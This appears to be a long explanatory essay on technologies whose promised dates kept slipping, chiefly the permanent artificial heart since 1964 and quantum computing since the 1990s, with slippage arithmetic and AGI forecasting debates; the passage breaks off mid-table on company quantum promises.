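# Technical goals whose promised dates kept receding, and what they suggest about AGI

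## What counts as a repeatedly deferred goal, and how to measure slippage

Some technologies have repeatedly missed their promised dates. Developers name a year, the year passes, and they or their successors name a later one. Examples include the permanent artificial heart, practical quantum computers, flying cars, supersonic travel for ordinary passengers and crewed missions to Mars. In some of these fields the promises go back about sixty years. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly an AI system able to do the full range of human cognitive work, also has a history of missed dates, which sceptics tend to cite when somebody gives a new one, saying that AGI is "always twenty years away".

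It is hard to tell from that remark which dates the speaker is comparing. The speaker may mean a single forecaster who said 2010 in 1990 and 2030 in 2010. They may mean a whole field, in which different people in different decades happened to predict dates about the same number of years away. Or they may only mean that earlier dates passed without result, which could be true even if the current predicted date is right.

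Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the version about the field. They took 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950, reduced each to a single year, and calculated how many years ahead it was. Of the 62 expert predictions, 21 were for 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions. These form a cluster, but nearly two thirds of all the predictions fall outside it, and Armstrong and Sotala call the expert figure weak evidence. The count also pools different people's predictions without following anyone over time, so it cannot show whether any forecaster ever moved a date.

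### Deferred goals and their neighbours

A deferred goal here means a declared technical goal that has missed at least two promised dates and that people still pursue. Fusion power is an example. According to Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*, David J. Rose thought in February 1968 that full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the power grid 20 to 30 years after that, or between about 1993 and 2003. Half a century later, governments and start-ups were still working on it, with new target dates.

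The definition leaves out hopes that never had a date, such as "one day machines will think", because there is no deadline to miss. It also leaves out abandoned goals, because people stop promising dates once the work stops, leaving no further slippage to measure.

Late projects are harder to separate from repeatedly deferred goals. In 1997 NASA planned to launch the James Webb Space Telescope in 2007. After missing several dates, it launched the telescope on 25 December 2021. The telescope was literally a deferred goal for much of that time, but its builders knew broadly how to make one, since Hubble was already in orbit, and could list most of the remaining work. Armstrong and Sotala similarly distinguish "grind", which takes labour and money, from "insight", which takes new ideas. They argue that people estimate grind tolerably well, at least on other people's projects. Insight is much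 harder to date. The distinction is not sharp, and part of the dispute over AGI is about whether the remaining work is grind or insight.

Measuring lateness also requires the goal to stay the same. The strict goal is the goal as first declared, with all its conditions. A pump that supports a patient for some weeks until a transplant may be useful, but it does not meet the strict goal of a permanent artificial heart. Counting such weaker versions as successes greatly reduces the number of missed dates.

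### The arithmetic of slippage

The horizon of a prediction is the number of years between the day it is made and the date it gives. The slippage rate is the number of years the promised date moves for each calendar year that passes. Project managers chart this with milestone trend analysis, which IAPM's *Avoid delays with milestone trend analysis* explains step by step. They plot each milestone's promised date against regular reporting dates. The slope of the resulting line is the slippage rate, so the line is flat when the date holds and rises when it slips.

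If the rate stays constant, the arrival date follows. Let the current horizon be h years and the slippage rate s. After t more years the promised date will lie h + st years from today. The goal arrives when the calendar catches up with the promise, that is when t = h + st, which gives

t = h / (1 − s), for s below 1.

Suppose that in 2000 a laboratory promises a device for 2020, and in 2010 it changes the date to 2028. The date has moved eight years in ten, so s is 0.8. The horizon in 2010 is 18 years, but if the date keeps slipping at that rate, the device will arrive 18/(1 − 0.8) = 90 years later, in 2100. If the laboratory had said 2025 instead, s would be 0.5, the horizon 15 years, and arrival 30 years off. The table adds other promises the laboratory might have made in 2010.

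| Date promised in 2010 | Slippage rate | Horizon in 2010 (years) | Arrival if the rate holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −0.5 | 5 | 2013 |
| 2020 | 0 | 10 | 2020 |
| 2025 | 0.5 | 15 | 2040 |
| 2027 | 0.7 | 17 | 2067 |
| 2028 | 0.8 | 18 | 2100 |
| 2029 | 0.9 | 19 | 2200 |
| 2030 | 1 | 20 | never; the goal stays 20 years away |
| 2032 | 1.2 | 22 | never; the goal gets further away |

"Always twenty years away" is the row with a rate of exactly 1. A letter in Physics Today, by a writer with sixty years in plasma physics, describes something worse. The wait for a reactor always matched the age of the research: a decade into the work it stood at ten years, and two decades later it had grown to thirty. There the promised date moves two years for every year that passes, a slippage rate of 2. (The letter is partly a joke. Fusion researchers' published estimates have wandered more than that: their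 horizon lengthened until the early 2000s and has since shortened.)

A negative rate means that the promised date is moving towards the present, as it has in recent AI forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. It defined an automated coder as AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers. The rate is between −5 and −6. With that rate, the formula would predict an automated coder about four months later, in the summer of 2026, which forecasters with a median of 2028 plainly did not believe.

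The table also shows that the formula is sensitive to small changes. Moving the 2010 promise by one year, from 2028 to 2029, delays the predicted arrival by a century, because the formula divides by a number close to zero. The Webb telescope offers a real test of the method. In 2018 the cartoonist Randall Munroe plotted its planned launch dates against the years in which NASA had announced them. According to explain xkcd's *JWST Delays*, the fitted line had a slope of about two thirds and predicted a launch in late 2026, while NASA's own date at the time was March 2021. The telescope launched in December 2021, nine months after NASA's date and about five years before the extrapolated one. The same calculation in 2006, when the planned launch had slipped from 2007 to 2014 over nine years, would have given 2042. A recollection on NASA Watch describes a similar chart on an office door at Berkeley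 shortly before Hubble's launch. A straight line through the time remaining gave a launch far later than advertised, and a curve through the same points never reached zero.

Both telescopes were late projects, where slippage should fall as engineers finish the uncertain parts, so the formula was likely to overshoot. Deferred goals pose a different problem, because chance alone can make their dates slip. Suppose that a goal has the same probability of success every year until somebody reaches it. Epoch AI describes a model of AGI that works this way, with each calendar year as one trial. If the yearly chance of success is 1 in 20, the average wait is 20 years, and after ten failures it is still 20 years. An honest forecaster who knew the exact odds would give the same horizon every January and show a slippage rate of 1, even though the goal would eventually be reached.

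A forecaster who does not know the odds of success has to estimate them from past failures. One old method is Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly chance of success as equally likely. After n failed years, the rule gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success in the next year and a 50% chance of success within the next n + 1 years. That 50% point is 11 years away after 10 years of failure, and 31 years away after 30. A forecaster who knows only the time elapsed will keep moving the date back, almost exactly as in the fusion joke, without any optimism or salesmanship. So a slippage rate of 1 or more does not by itself prove bad faith, and it does not mean the goal will never be reached. According to the letter in Physics Today, people used to tell the same thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

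Measured slippage can also be noise. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports on a 2019 survey of some of the machine-learning researchers who had answered a similar survey in 2016. Their combined forecast of when there would be an even chance of human-level machine intelligence had slipped 14 years, from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was small and the change was not statistically significant.

### Reference classes and base rates

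If a goal's own promised dates predict it badly, a forecaster can look at other goals instead. A reference class is a set of past cases similar enough to a new one to predict it from, and a base rate is the share of that class in which a given outcome occurred. If 6 of 30 comparable goals were achieved within twenty years of their second missed date, the base rate is 20 per cent. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls this method the "outside view". The forecaster places the project in the spread of results from similar ones, without trying to foresee the particular events that will help or hinder it.

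The outside view, which forecasts a project from the record of similar ones, has an obvious appeal for something that has never existed. There is no record of AGI projects succeeding, and a forecast built from the details of one plan leaves out problems its author has not thought of. But the method works best for familiar projects, which need it least. Someone estimating the cost of an ordinary railway can find plenty of other railways for comparison, while AGI might have no real precedent. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) strongly favours the outside view but concedes that choosing the class is partly an art and that the method may miss outcomes beyond all precedent.

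Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how much effort had gone into it since 1956 and that it had not arrived. Laplace's rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, but Davidson rejected that figure because the rule implies a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year of research. He instead chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, based on reference classes such as ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. After he also counted researchers and computing power as trials, his overall estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1 to 18 per cent.

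Those numbers are now out of date, and they deliberately ignored how close AI systems had come to AGI. One result still matters for the argument from missed dates. If the yearly chance of success starts at 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower it only to about 1 in 364. Anyone who already expected a long wait therefore learns little from those failures. In Davidson's model, a very low probability requires a belief, held before the research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, because the failures alone don't lower the probability that far.

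### Which AGI?

Measuring slippage requires being able to say when a goal has been reached, which is easy for a crewed landing on Mars but harder for AGI. AI researchers have pursued something like AGI since the field's founding meeting at Dartmouth in 1956, but the name came decades later. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg proposed it in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. So there is no original wording to use as the strict goal, and later definitions differ. Davidson means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, require only most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses the abilities of a well-educated adult in ten cognitive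 domains as its standard, on which GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent.

The wording of a survey question can change whether AGI appears to be getting closer or receding. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) compares surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022 and 2023. Some questions asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others asked the same about every occupation. In 2023 the answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the dates ought to be close. Between 2016 and 2022 the forecast for tasks moved one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060, while the forecast for occupations moved from 2136 to 2164, slipping by nearly five years per year. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap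 between the two forecasts.

A date for AGI is close to useless without the definition used, and comparing two dates that lack definitions is even less useful. By the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, reports that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates AGI's arrival to the first large language models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who uses the term to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, still expected AGI to be two to three years away when Kanchwala wrote *'It's Soon'* (2026).

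### What different kinds of evidence can show

Case histories are the best source on the causes of delay, such as a material that failed or a government that withdrew its money. They can't provide a base rate, because the cases were usually chosen for being famously late. Old lists of forecasts that later researchers have scored item by item do provide rates, because the lists were made before anyone knew the results, but they seldom explain why a particular forecast was wrong.

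Experiments can isolate a single bias, for instance by asking people when they will finish a task and then recording when they do. But most of the tasks are small, such as a student's essay, and applying the results to a sixty-year research programme requires further argument. Records of successive predictions show that dates moved but usually not why. Kokotajlo and colleagues did list their reasons, which included new measurements of how long a software task AI systems can complete. Survey medians don't come with reasons. Researchers' median date for machines that can do every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the two, but the medians can't show how much of the change it caused.

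## The permanent artificial heart since 1964

A total artificial heart is a pump that replaces both ventricles, the lower chambers that do most of the heart's pumping. Surgeons cut out the ventricles to make room for it, so the patient cannot live if it stops. A ventricular assist device helps a heart that stays in place. The US government began paying for the development of a permanent total artificial heart in 1964, and the surviving letters, panel reports and official chronology let us compare what the planners expected with what went wrong.

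### A human test by Valentine's Day 1970

Medical researchers told Congress in 1963 that they could develop an artificial heart if they had more money, particularly for bioengineering. The following year the National Heart Institute, part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), started a programme with $581,000. According to the Institute of Medicine's *A Chronology of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute Artificial Heart Program*, the Heart Institute's advisory council wanted to run it like the space programme because it saw the remaining problems as "largely engineering in nature". *Artificial Hearts and Cardiac Assist Devices* (Caplan and Zink, 1995, since revised) gives the programme's goal as testing a total artificial heart in a human by 14 February 1970.

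On 24 June 1964, Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist with some experience of space research, wrote to Ralph Knutti, the heart institute's director, that building an artificial heart was technically difficult but easily manageable with existing science. He wanted a single engineering programme to replace scattered academic studies. He compared the device to a sophisticated spacecraft instrument and estimated its cost at about $100 million, a tenth of his figure for a supersonic transport. He was already worried about a rush to manufacture the first pumps. He expected many of the academics working on the heart to shout down his plan, which discouraged him but did not make him doubt it.

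Knutti's reply for NIH (1964) was friendly but rather less confident. The leaders of NASA and the Atomic Energy Commission had decided against a systems study of the heart. A cabinet secretary had to personally sign any contract above $25,000. Knutti also admitted that his institute's staff, who were supposed to copy the space programme, were "novices" at development contracts.

James Shannon, the director of NIH, thought a full-scale effort was premature. In 1966 he wrote to the Surgeon General and the health secretary that totally replacing the heart was not yet feasible, and that concentrating money on it would hold back other ways of reducing deaths from heart disease. A year later he persuaded Congress that the work could be done for less than the $10 million a year it was providing. He put $8.5 million into research contracts, about a third of it for power sources.

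In 1969 a task force of ten people, nine of them from medicine, concluded that the programme's most serious technical problem was finding materials fully compatible with human blood. It knew of no way to run wires or hoses through the skin without risking a fatal infection, and it thought an implantable power source was years away. It considered assist devices promising.

### The nuclear heart and the 1988 reversal

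On 14 February 1972, exactly two years after the 1970 deadline passed, a team from Harvard and Thermo Electron put a nuclear-powered assist pump into a calf. The Harvard Crimson reported the announcement that March. Lowell Harmison, who ran the federal programme, said that a nuclear-powered artificial heart would be ready "for consideration of human clinical testing" at the end of the decade. The institute suggested in its press release that a decision to develop clinical systems might come within three and a half to four years.

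In 1973 a panel drawn mostly from outside biomedical research advised strongly against the nuclear design because of the radiation risk to the public. The Atomic Energy Commission withdrew its support, and the heart institute stopped research on nuclear power in 1974. By then the institute was putting most of its effort into assist devices.

In 1985 another working group urged NIH to resume funding a permanent heart, and in January 1988 the heart institute awarded more than $22 million to four research groups. In May it announced that it would suspend the work in September. Claude Lenfant, its director, explained that implantable assist devices were nearly ready for human trials and that he could not afford both. Reports of complications in patients with artificial hearts had also influenced him. (Caplan and Zink date the cancellation to January, which is when the institute awarded the contracts.)

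The contractors protested to Congress. Two of the four were in Utah and Massachusetts, the home states of Senators Orrin Hatch and Edward Kennedy, who led the committee that authorised NIH's work. Hatch drafted a bill, with Kennedy's backing, that would have made NIH honour existing contracts before starting new programmes, and NIH restored the money. By 1991, according to the Institute of Medicine's *History and Methods of This Evaluation*, all four projects were proceeding on their original plans and had funding committed until September 1993, so the cancellation probably delayed them only a little.

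### What happened to the patients

Denton Cooley had implanted a total artificial heart in Haskell Karp on 4 April 1969, ten months before the programme's deadline. Cooley wanted to keep Karp alive until a donor heart arrived. A bedside console drove the pump with compressed air through hoses in the chest wall. The pump supported Karp for 64 hours, and he died 32 hours after the transplant. Taken literally, this met the goal of a human test, but the programme had set out to build a permanent heart that would fit entirely inside the body.

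In December 1982, Barney Clark, a retired dentist, became the first patient to receive an artificial heart as a permanent replacement. His device, the Jarvik-7, was developed in Utah and was also driven by air from outside the body. Clark lived for 112 days, needed three more operations, and asked more than once for the machine to be turned off. According to *The Total Artificial Heart* (Masarone, Gravino and colleagues, 2025), the four other patients who received a permanent Jarvik-7 lived for 620, 488, 229 and about 11 days. Two died of strokes, and two of complications including infection, bleeding and kidney failure. Surgeons then used the Jarvik-7 mainly as a bridge, a temporary pump for people awaiting a transplant. By April 1989 they had tried it in 92 such patients, of whom 63 received donor hearts and 35 survived.

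Abiomed, one of the four contractors of 1988, came closest to the original design. Its AbioCor worked without any tube or wire through the skin, and a patient first received one in July 2001. WBUR's *A Danvers Company To Sell Artificial Hearts* (2006) reported that of the 14 men in the trial, two died from the operation and another never regained consciousness. The rest lived for five months on average, and the longest survivor lived for 17 months.

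On 5 September 2006 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the AbioCor for patients who could not have a transplant. In *FDA Approval of First Totally Implanted Permanent Artificial Heart*, Nabel and Zerhouni celebrated the result on behalf of the heart institute and NIH, and Zerhouni wrote that their long-term commitment had helped make the dream a reality. The approval nominally met the strict goal, 42 years after the programme began. But the manufacturer expected few patients, and the device later left the market because of strokes and other complications.

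This approval seems to contradict Bagley's statement in *With “Real Momentum,” Total Artificial Heart Technology Faces Defining Chapter* (2026) that the SynCardia heart is the only one ever approved in the United States. *Heart Failure and Mechanical Circulatory Assist Devices* (2013) counts two. The counts differ because the AbioCor had a humanitarian device exemption (FDA, *Summary of Safety and Probable Benefit*, 2006). This exemption requires evidence of "probable benefit", a lower standard than ordinary approval, and limits use to 4,000 patients a year (The Hospitalist, *FDA Approves First Artificial Implantable Heart*). SynCardia's heart has had ordinary approval since 2004, but only as a bridge to transplant. The AbioCor is therefore the only permanent total heart the FDA has approved, and it was approved under the lower standard and is no longer sold.

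The SynCardia is a descendant of the Jarvik-7. In its main trial 79 per cent of patients survived to transplant, against 46 per cent of a comparison group. The trial was not randomised, so differences between the two groups may explain some of the gap. Masarone and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 299 patients in which 76 per cent were alive after three months and 42 per cent after a year.

A few people have lived much longer with one. Picard Medical (2026), SynCardia's parent company, announced that a 29-year-old had received a donor heart on 24 February 2026 after 1,636 days on the device. That is not the record. MPO's *Turkish Man Becomes World’s Longest Supported SynCardia Total Artificial Heart Patient* (2017) describes a former footballer who had already passed 1,700 days, and Picard Medical's *Picard Celebrates Patient Living a World-Record of Over Eight Years* (2025) reports a patient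 in Belgrade still alive after more than 2,900. (The company also places the five longest-supported patients in Belgrade, with the third at a little over three years, which is hard to square with the Turkish case.)

The French surgeon Alain Carpentier invented the Aeson, a heart lined with treated animal tissue. European regulators approved it as a bridge to transplant in 2020. In September 2024 its maker, CARMAT (2024), expected to resume a trial the next year in patients who could not have a transplant, and called permanent use its "ultimate goal". The company entered receivership in July 2025. According to CARMAT (2025), a court approved the sale of the business to a new company controlled by CARMAT's chairman that December. The new plan includes a study intended to win European approval for permanent use within two to three years.

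The Aeson did better clinically than financially. CARMAT's *EFICAS Study Results Confirm the Clinical Performance of the Aeson* (2026) reported that 72.7 per cent of 55 patients met the main endpoint of a study of the device as a bridge to transplant, against a historical benchmark of 38 per cent. A benchmark from past patients is weaker evidence than a control group treated at the same time. Euronews' *French heart surgeon Alain Carpentier, creator of Carmat artificial heart, dies* (2026) reported that 122 patients in some 12 countries had received his device by the time he died.

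The newest design to reach patients comes from BiVACOR, a company founded by the Australian engineer Daniel Timms. It has one moving part, a spinning rotor held in place by magnets, which pumps blood to the lungs from one side and to the body from the other. The Texas Heart Institute (2024) reported that the first patient received it on 9 July 2024 and a donor heart eight days later. BiVACOR says all of the first five US patients received donor hearts. Their doctors put them back on the transplant list quickly, so these cases could not show how long the pump would last.

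A patient in Sydney received a donor heart after 105 days with the device (Monash University, *Australia’s first durable total artificial heart implant announced as a success*, 2025). Clark had lived a week longer with the Jarvik-7, but the Sydney patient went home with the device and survived. Two later patients in Australia died of bleeding inside the skull several weeks after their operations. An independent review blamed the management of blood pressure and anticoagulants, not the device. But patients with mechanical hearts usually need anticoagulants because of the device, so this finding is only partly reassuring. In March 2026 Bagley expected another 15 US patients to receive the pump in the following months. Fernandez reported in *First UCSF Health Patient to Move from Total Artificial Heart to Transplant* that the San Francisco hospital also planned to open a trial of the pump.

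### The technical barriers

Clotting has been a problem throughout. Blood tends to clot when it flows over plastic, metal and mechanical valves instead of the living lining of blood vessels. A clot that breaks loose can block an artery in the brain. Anticoagulants reduce that risk but make bleeding more likely. *Why Total Artificial Hearts Fail* (Fuchs and Kadio, 2026) describes how a pump can make the bleeding worse. Strong shear, the force between layers of blood moving at different speeds, unfolds von Willebrand factor, a long protein that helps wounds to clot. An enzyme can then cut it into shorter pieces that work less well. The patient can become prone to both clots in the device and bleeding elsewhere, and changing the dose of anticoagulant cannot fix both. The Aeson may have avoided part of this problem. Its animal tissue and gentler flow left the protein intact in its first ten patients,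 over a combined 2,087 days.

Shear also breaks red blood cells. Cooley's 1969 pump destroyed them so quickly that Karp's kidneys failed. Nitric oxide keeps small blood vessels open, and the haemoglobin that spills out of broken cells removes it about 1,000 times as efficiently as haemoglobin inside cells does. Engineers have made more progress on this problem than on clotting. Modern total artificial hearts do not consistently break red cells, although they can still damage them in subtler ways.

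Any tube or wire through the skin leaves a permanent way in for bacteria. They form biofilms, layers of microbes that resist antibiotics and the immune system. In 66 long-term implants of total artificial hearts in calves, researchers in Brno found that infection was the leading cause of death. Prevention and treatment raised survival from 39 to 293 days without eliminating the infections. *Contemporary Mechanical Support Devices for Temporary and Long-Term Applications* reports that, of 47 patients who lived on the SynCardia for more than a year, just over half had a systemic infection and 27 per cent had an infection along the tubes.

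Plutonium power would have eliminated the tubes and wires. The AbioCor instead used a coil outside the body to send energy through the skin to an implanted receiver, with an internal battery that lasted up to half an hour. No total artificial heart now on the market receives power through the skin. SynCardia performed the first in vivo implantations of a fully implantable successor only in February 2026, according to MedTech Spectrum's *SynCardia Completes First In Vivo Implantations of Next-Generation Emperor Total Artificial Heart* (2026). BiVACOR's pump still uses a cable, but it needs only about one watt for each litre of blood it pumps per minute, or roughly five watts for an adult at rest. This low power requirement makes transmission through the skin more practical.

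The pump also has to fit in the patient's chest. The standard SynCardia needs a chest at least 10 centimetres deep and a body surface area above 1.7 square metres, which excludes many women and nearly all children. In one comparison, 63 per cent of SynCardia patients with a surface area of 1.8 square metres or less died, compared with 14 per cent of larger patients. A smaller version pumps less blood, sometimes too little for a patient with a severe infection.

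Finally, a pump that beats wears out. At 100 beats a minute the sum is

100 × 60 × 24 = 144,000 beats a day

144,000 × 365 = 52.56 million beats a year.

To last ten years, a heart like SynCardia's would have to beat more than half a billion times, bending a membrane and working its valves each time. Two of the 47 long-term SynCardia patients died when a membrane ruptured. Bagley calls mechanical failure inevitable over time in such designs, relying largely on William Cohn, a surgeon who is also BiVACOR's chief medical officer. The Belgrade patient's 2,900 days come to about 418 million beats at 100 beats a minute, which suggests that failure can take years, but this is the best result from more than 2,100 implants. BiVACOR's rotor has no valves or membranes and touches nothing as it spins, so this kind of wear should not occur, but it is not yet known whether the pump will run for ten years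 inside a person.

### The slippage rate

In 1964 the programme promised a human test by 1970. In 1972 its head said a heart would be ready to be considered for human testing in about 1980. The date had moved ten years in eight, a slippage rate of 1.25, and if that rate had continued, the heart would never have arrived.

Two points prove very little, since a straight line fits any two points exactly. These two also refer to different milestones, and the second depended on a nuclear power source that the government abandoned within two years. The result is also sensitive to which estimate is used. The 1972 press release gave an upper estimate of four years, or 1976, which would make the rate 6/8, or 0.75. The formula would then put arrival 4/(1 − 0.75) = 16 years later, in 1988, whereas the other official statement from the same week gives a result of never. The press release, however, was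 only about a decision to develop clinical systems.

Lenfant argued in 1988 that a totally implantable artificial heart was at least ten years away, and the Institute of Medicine predicted a reliable one by about 2005. In 2025, Masarone and colleagues thought an artificial heart that could replace the natural one indefinitely might appear within ten years.

| Year of forecast | Milestone | Date given | Horizon (years) |
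|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | First human test | 1970 | 6 |
| 1972 | Ready to be considered for human tests | About 1980 | 8 |
| 1988 | Totally implantable heart | 1998 at the earliest | At least 10 |
| 1991 | Reliable total heart | About 2005 | 14 |
| 2025 | Heart that can work indefinitely | By 2035 | 10 |

From the first row to the last, the promised date moved 65 years later over 61 years, or about 1.07 years per calendar year. That resembles the fusion joke, but five forecasts by different people are limited evidence, and Lenfant was defending a cancellation when he gave his. The milestones also became more demanding. A patient received a fully implanted total heart in 2001, 31 years after the first deadline. The 1991 forecast was off by only about a year if the AbioCor's approval counts. If "reliable" means that patients can expect to live with the heart for years, the promised device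 is more than two decades late.

### What caused the delay

The best-supported explanation is that the planners mistook an unsolved problem in biology for an engineering job or, in Armstrong and Sotala's terms, insight for grind. The 1969 task force identified blood compatibility and infection as obstacles, and Fuchs and Kadio still listed both among the main ones in 2026. Most of the permanent Jarvik-7 patients died of strokes, infection or bleeding while their pumps were still working. Engineering has helped. Some patients have lived for more than a decade on a single rotary assist device, and the Aeson's lining seems to have solved part of the blood problem. But nobody could have scheduled those advances in 1964, because nobody knew which materials or kinds of flow would work.

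Testing a design also took a long time. Cohn and his colleagues spent about eight and a half years putting pairs of rotary pumps into 68 large animals, only 30 of which lived longer than a week. The BiVACOR team then carried out about 40 successful animal implants before regulators asked for five consecutive animals to survive 30 days. Animal results could also be misleading, as with the Jarvik-7, which had kept some animals alive for up to eight months before Clark received his.

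The evidence that lack of money held back the artificial heart is weaker. From 1973 NIH spent roughly $10 million a year on assist devices for 15 years, or about $150 million before adjusting for inflation. That is more than Lederberg's price for the whole heart, though inflation had greatly reduced what it could buy, and most of the money went to a different device. More money for the total heart might have helped, but no better-funded programme exists for comparison. Carmat's insolvency is a clearer case, since it came in the year the company had planned to resume its trial for permanent use. Competition also mattered. Lenfant chose assist devices over the total heart when he could not pay for both, and transplants gave some patients another option.

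There is little sign that the early planners deliberately understated the difficulty. The researchers who testified in 1963 wanted money, but Lederberg worked in another field and was at least as optimistic. Shannon, whose agency stood to receive the funds, argued against a full-scale effort. The private companies are harder to judge. The Utah group had to market its heart to investors from 1976. Carmat gave its 2025 trial date alongside a sales forecast, ten months before the company entered receivership.

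## Practical quantum computing since the 1990s

Quantum computing started on firmer theoretical ground than the artificial heart. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer find the prime factors of a large number far faster than any known method on an ordinary computer. Much of the encryption on the internet, including RSA, depends on factoring being impractically slow. In 1995 and 1996 theorists including Shor worked out how a quantum computer could correct its own errors. These results set the strict goal of a machine that runs Shor's algorithm on numbers large enough to matter, or does some other useful job that ordinary computers cannot. The usual test is RSA-2048, an encryption key based on a number 2,048 binary digits long.

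Shvachko (2025), in *Quantum Computing Notes*, recalls hearing in the late 1990s that practical quantum computing was ten years away, and complains that the date has kept moving back ever since. By his count, quantum computers running Shor's algorithm had so far factored 15 and 21. Ordinary computers have factored much larger numbers. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports that an Anthropic researcher factored a 270-digit number using the company's AI model, Claude, and some idle graphics processors. Neither kind of computer can yet factor RSA-2048.

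### Qubits, noise and error correction

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a superposition of the two, written α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|², and destroys the superposition. The coefficients α and β are called amplitudes, and describing n qubits takes 2ⁿ of them. A measurement returns only one outcome, so a quantum algorithm has to make the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel.

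Any stray interaction with the surroundings spoils a superposition. According to Scientific American's *Quantum computing is reaching its make-or-break moment*, qubits made from superconducting circuits hold one for tens of microseconds. Single atoms and ions hold one for milliseconds but work more slowly. Both types therefore complete roughly the same number of operations before noise ruins the result, whereas breaking RSA-2048 would take billions of operations.

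Error correction spreads one logical qubit over many physical ones. The machine repeatedly measures checks that reveal where an error has occurred without revealing the stored value. But the extra qubits also make errors of their own. The threshold theorem states that if the physical error rate p is below a threshold p_th, adding qubits removes errors faster than it introduces them. For the surface code, the best-studied scheme, the threshold is about 1 per cent, and the logical error rate is proportional to

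(p/p_th)^((d + 1)/2).

Here d is the code's distance, a measure of its size. A code of distance d can correct (d − 1)/2 errors at once, so it takes one more than that, (d + 1)/2, to defeat it. With a physical error rate of 0.1 per cent, p/p_th is 0.1. At distance 11 the factor is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. The code needs d² qubits to hold the data and d² − 1 for the checks:

121 + 120 = 241 physical qubits for one logical qubit.

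The result depends heavily on hardware quality. If p/p_th is 0.5, distance 11 gives a factor of only 1 in 64, and reaching one in a million requires distance 39 and 3,041 physical qubits. If the ratio is above 1, enlarging the code makes errors more frequent.

### The roadmap of 2004

The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), which funded research for US intelligence agencies, commissioned a plan from a panel of leading physicists and computer scientists, who wrote a first version in 2002 and revised it in April 2004. ARDA's *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004) called for researchers by 2007 to "encode a single qubit into the state of a logical qubit" made from several physical ones, "perform repetitive error correction of the logical qubit", and transfer its state to another set of physical qubits "with high fidelity". By 2012, they were to "implement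 a concatenated quantum error-correcting code", which has smaller codes nested inside it. The panel thought the 2007 goals would take about ten physical qubits and the 2012 goal about 50.

It seems fair to count the panel's dates as promises, with some allowance for its disclaimer. The panel called its overall objective for 2012 "a desired outcome, not a prediction". But a few pages later it wrote that it was "realistic to predict" small-scale fault-tolerant computing within a decade, meaning computing in which error correction keeps up with the errors.

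In 2021 a team at Honeywell, whose quantum business became part of Quantinuum, ran repeated rounds of error correction on a logical qubit in an ion trap. The target date for that goal had been 2007, fourteen years earlier. The trap held ten qubits, the number the panel had expected. Researchers had enough qubits by 2011, when physicists in Innsbruck had entangled 14 ions, but controlling them accurately enough took much longer. The panel had warned in 2004 that gates were far from the required precision.

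The panel also expected the 2012 machine to approach the limit of what ordinary computers could simulate. In October 2019, seven years after the panel's date, Google announced a 53-qubit processor that it said had passed this limit. The processor did not use error correction, and other researchers later reproduced its calculation on ordinary hardware.

A committee of the US National Academies was more cautious in its 2019 report on quantum computing. The committee thought it highly unlikely that anyone would build a machine able to break RSA-2048 within the next decade, and declined to predict when one would arrive. With two or three years left, that forecast looks likely to hold.

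### What the companies promised

Company dates are easier to score, because companies often named a product.

| Company | Year of promise | Promise | Date given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2017 | A calculation beyond ordinary computers | End of 2017 | Announced in October 2019; others later matched it |
| Microsoft | 2018 | A commercial quantum computer | 2023 | Missed |
| Rigetti | 2018 | A 128-qubit chip | August 2019 | Missed; 84 qubits in late 2024 |
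| IBM | 2020 | Chips with 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2021, 2022 and 2023 | Met all three dates |
| PsiQuantum | About 2021 | A useful machine with a million qubits | About 2025 | Missed; in 2024 it gave 2027 for a site in Brisbane |
| Google | 2021 | A useful error-corrected computer | 2029 | Not yet due |
| IBM | 2022 | A system with more than 4,000 qubits | 2025 | Missed; IBM changed its plan |

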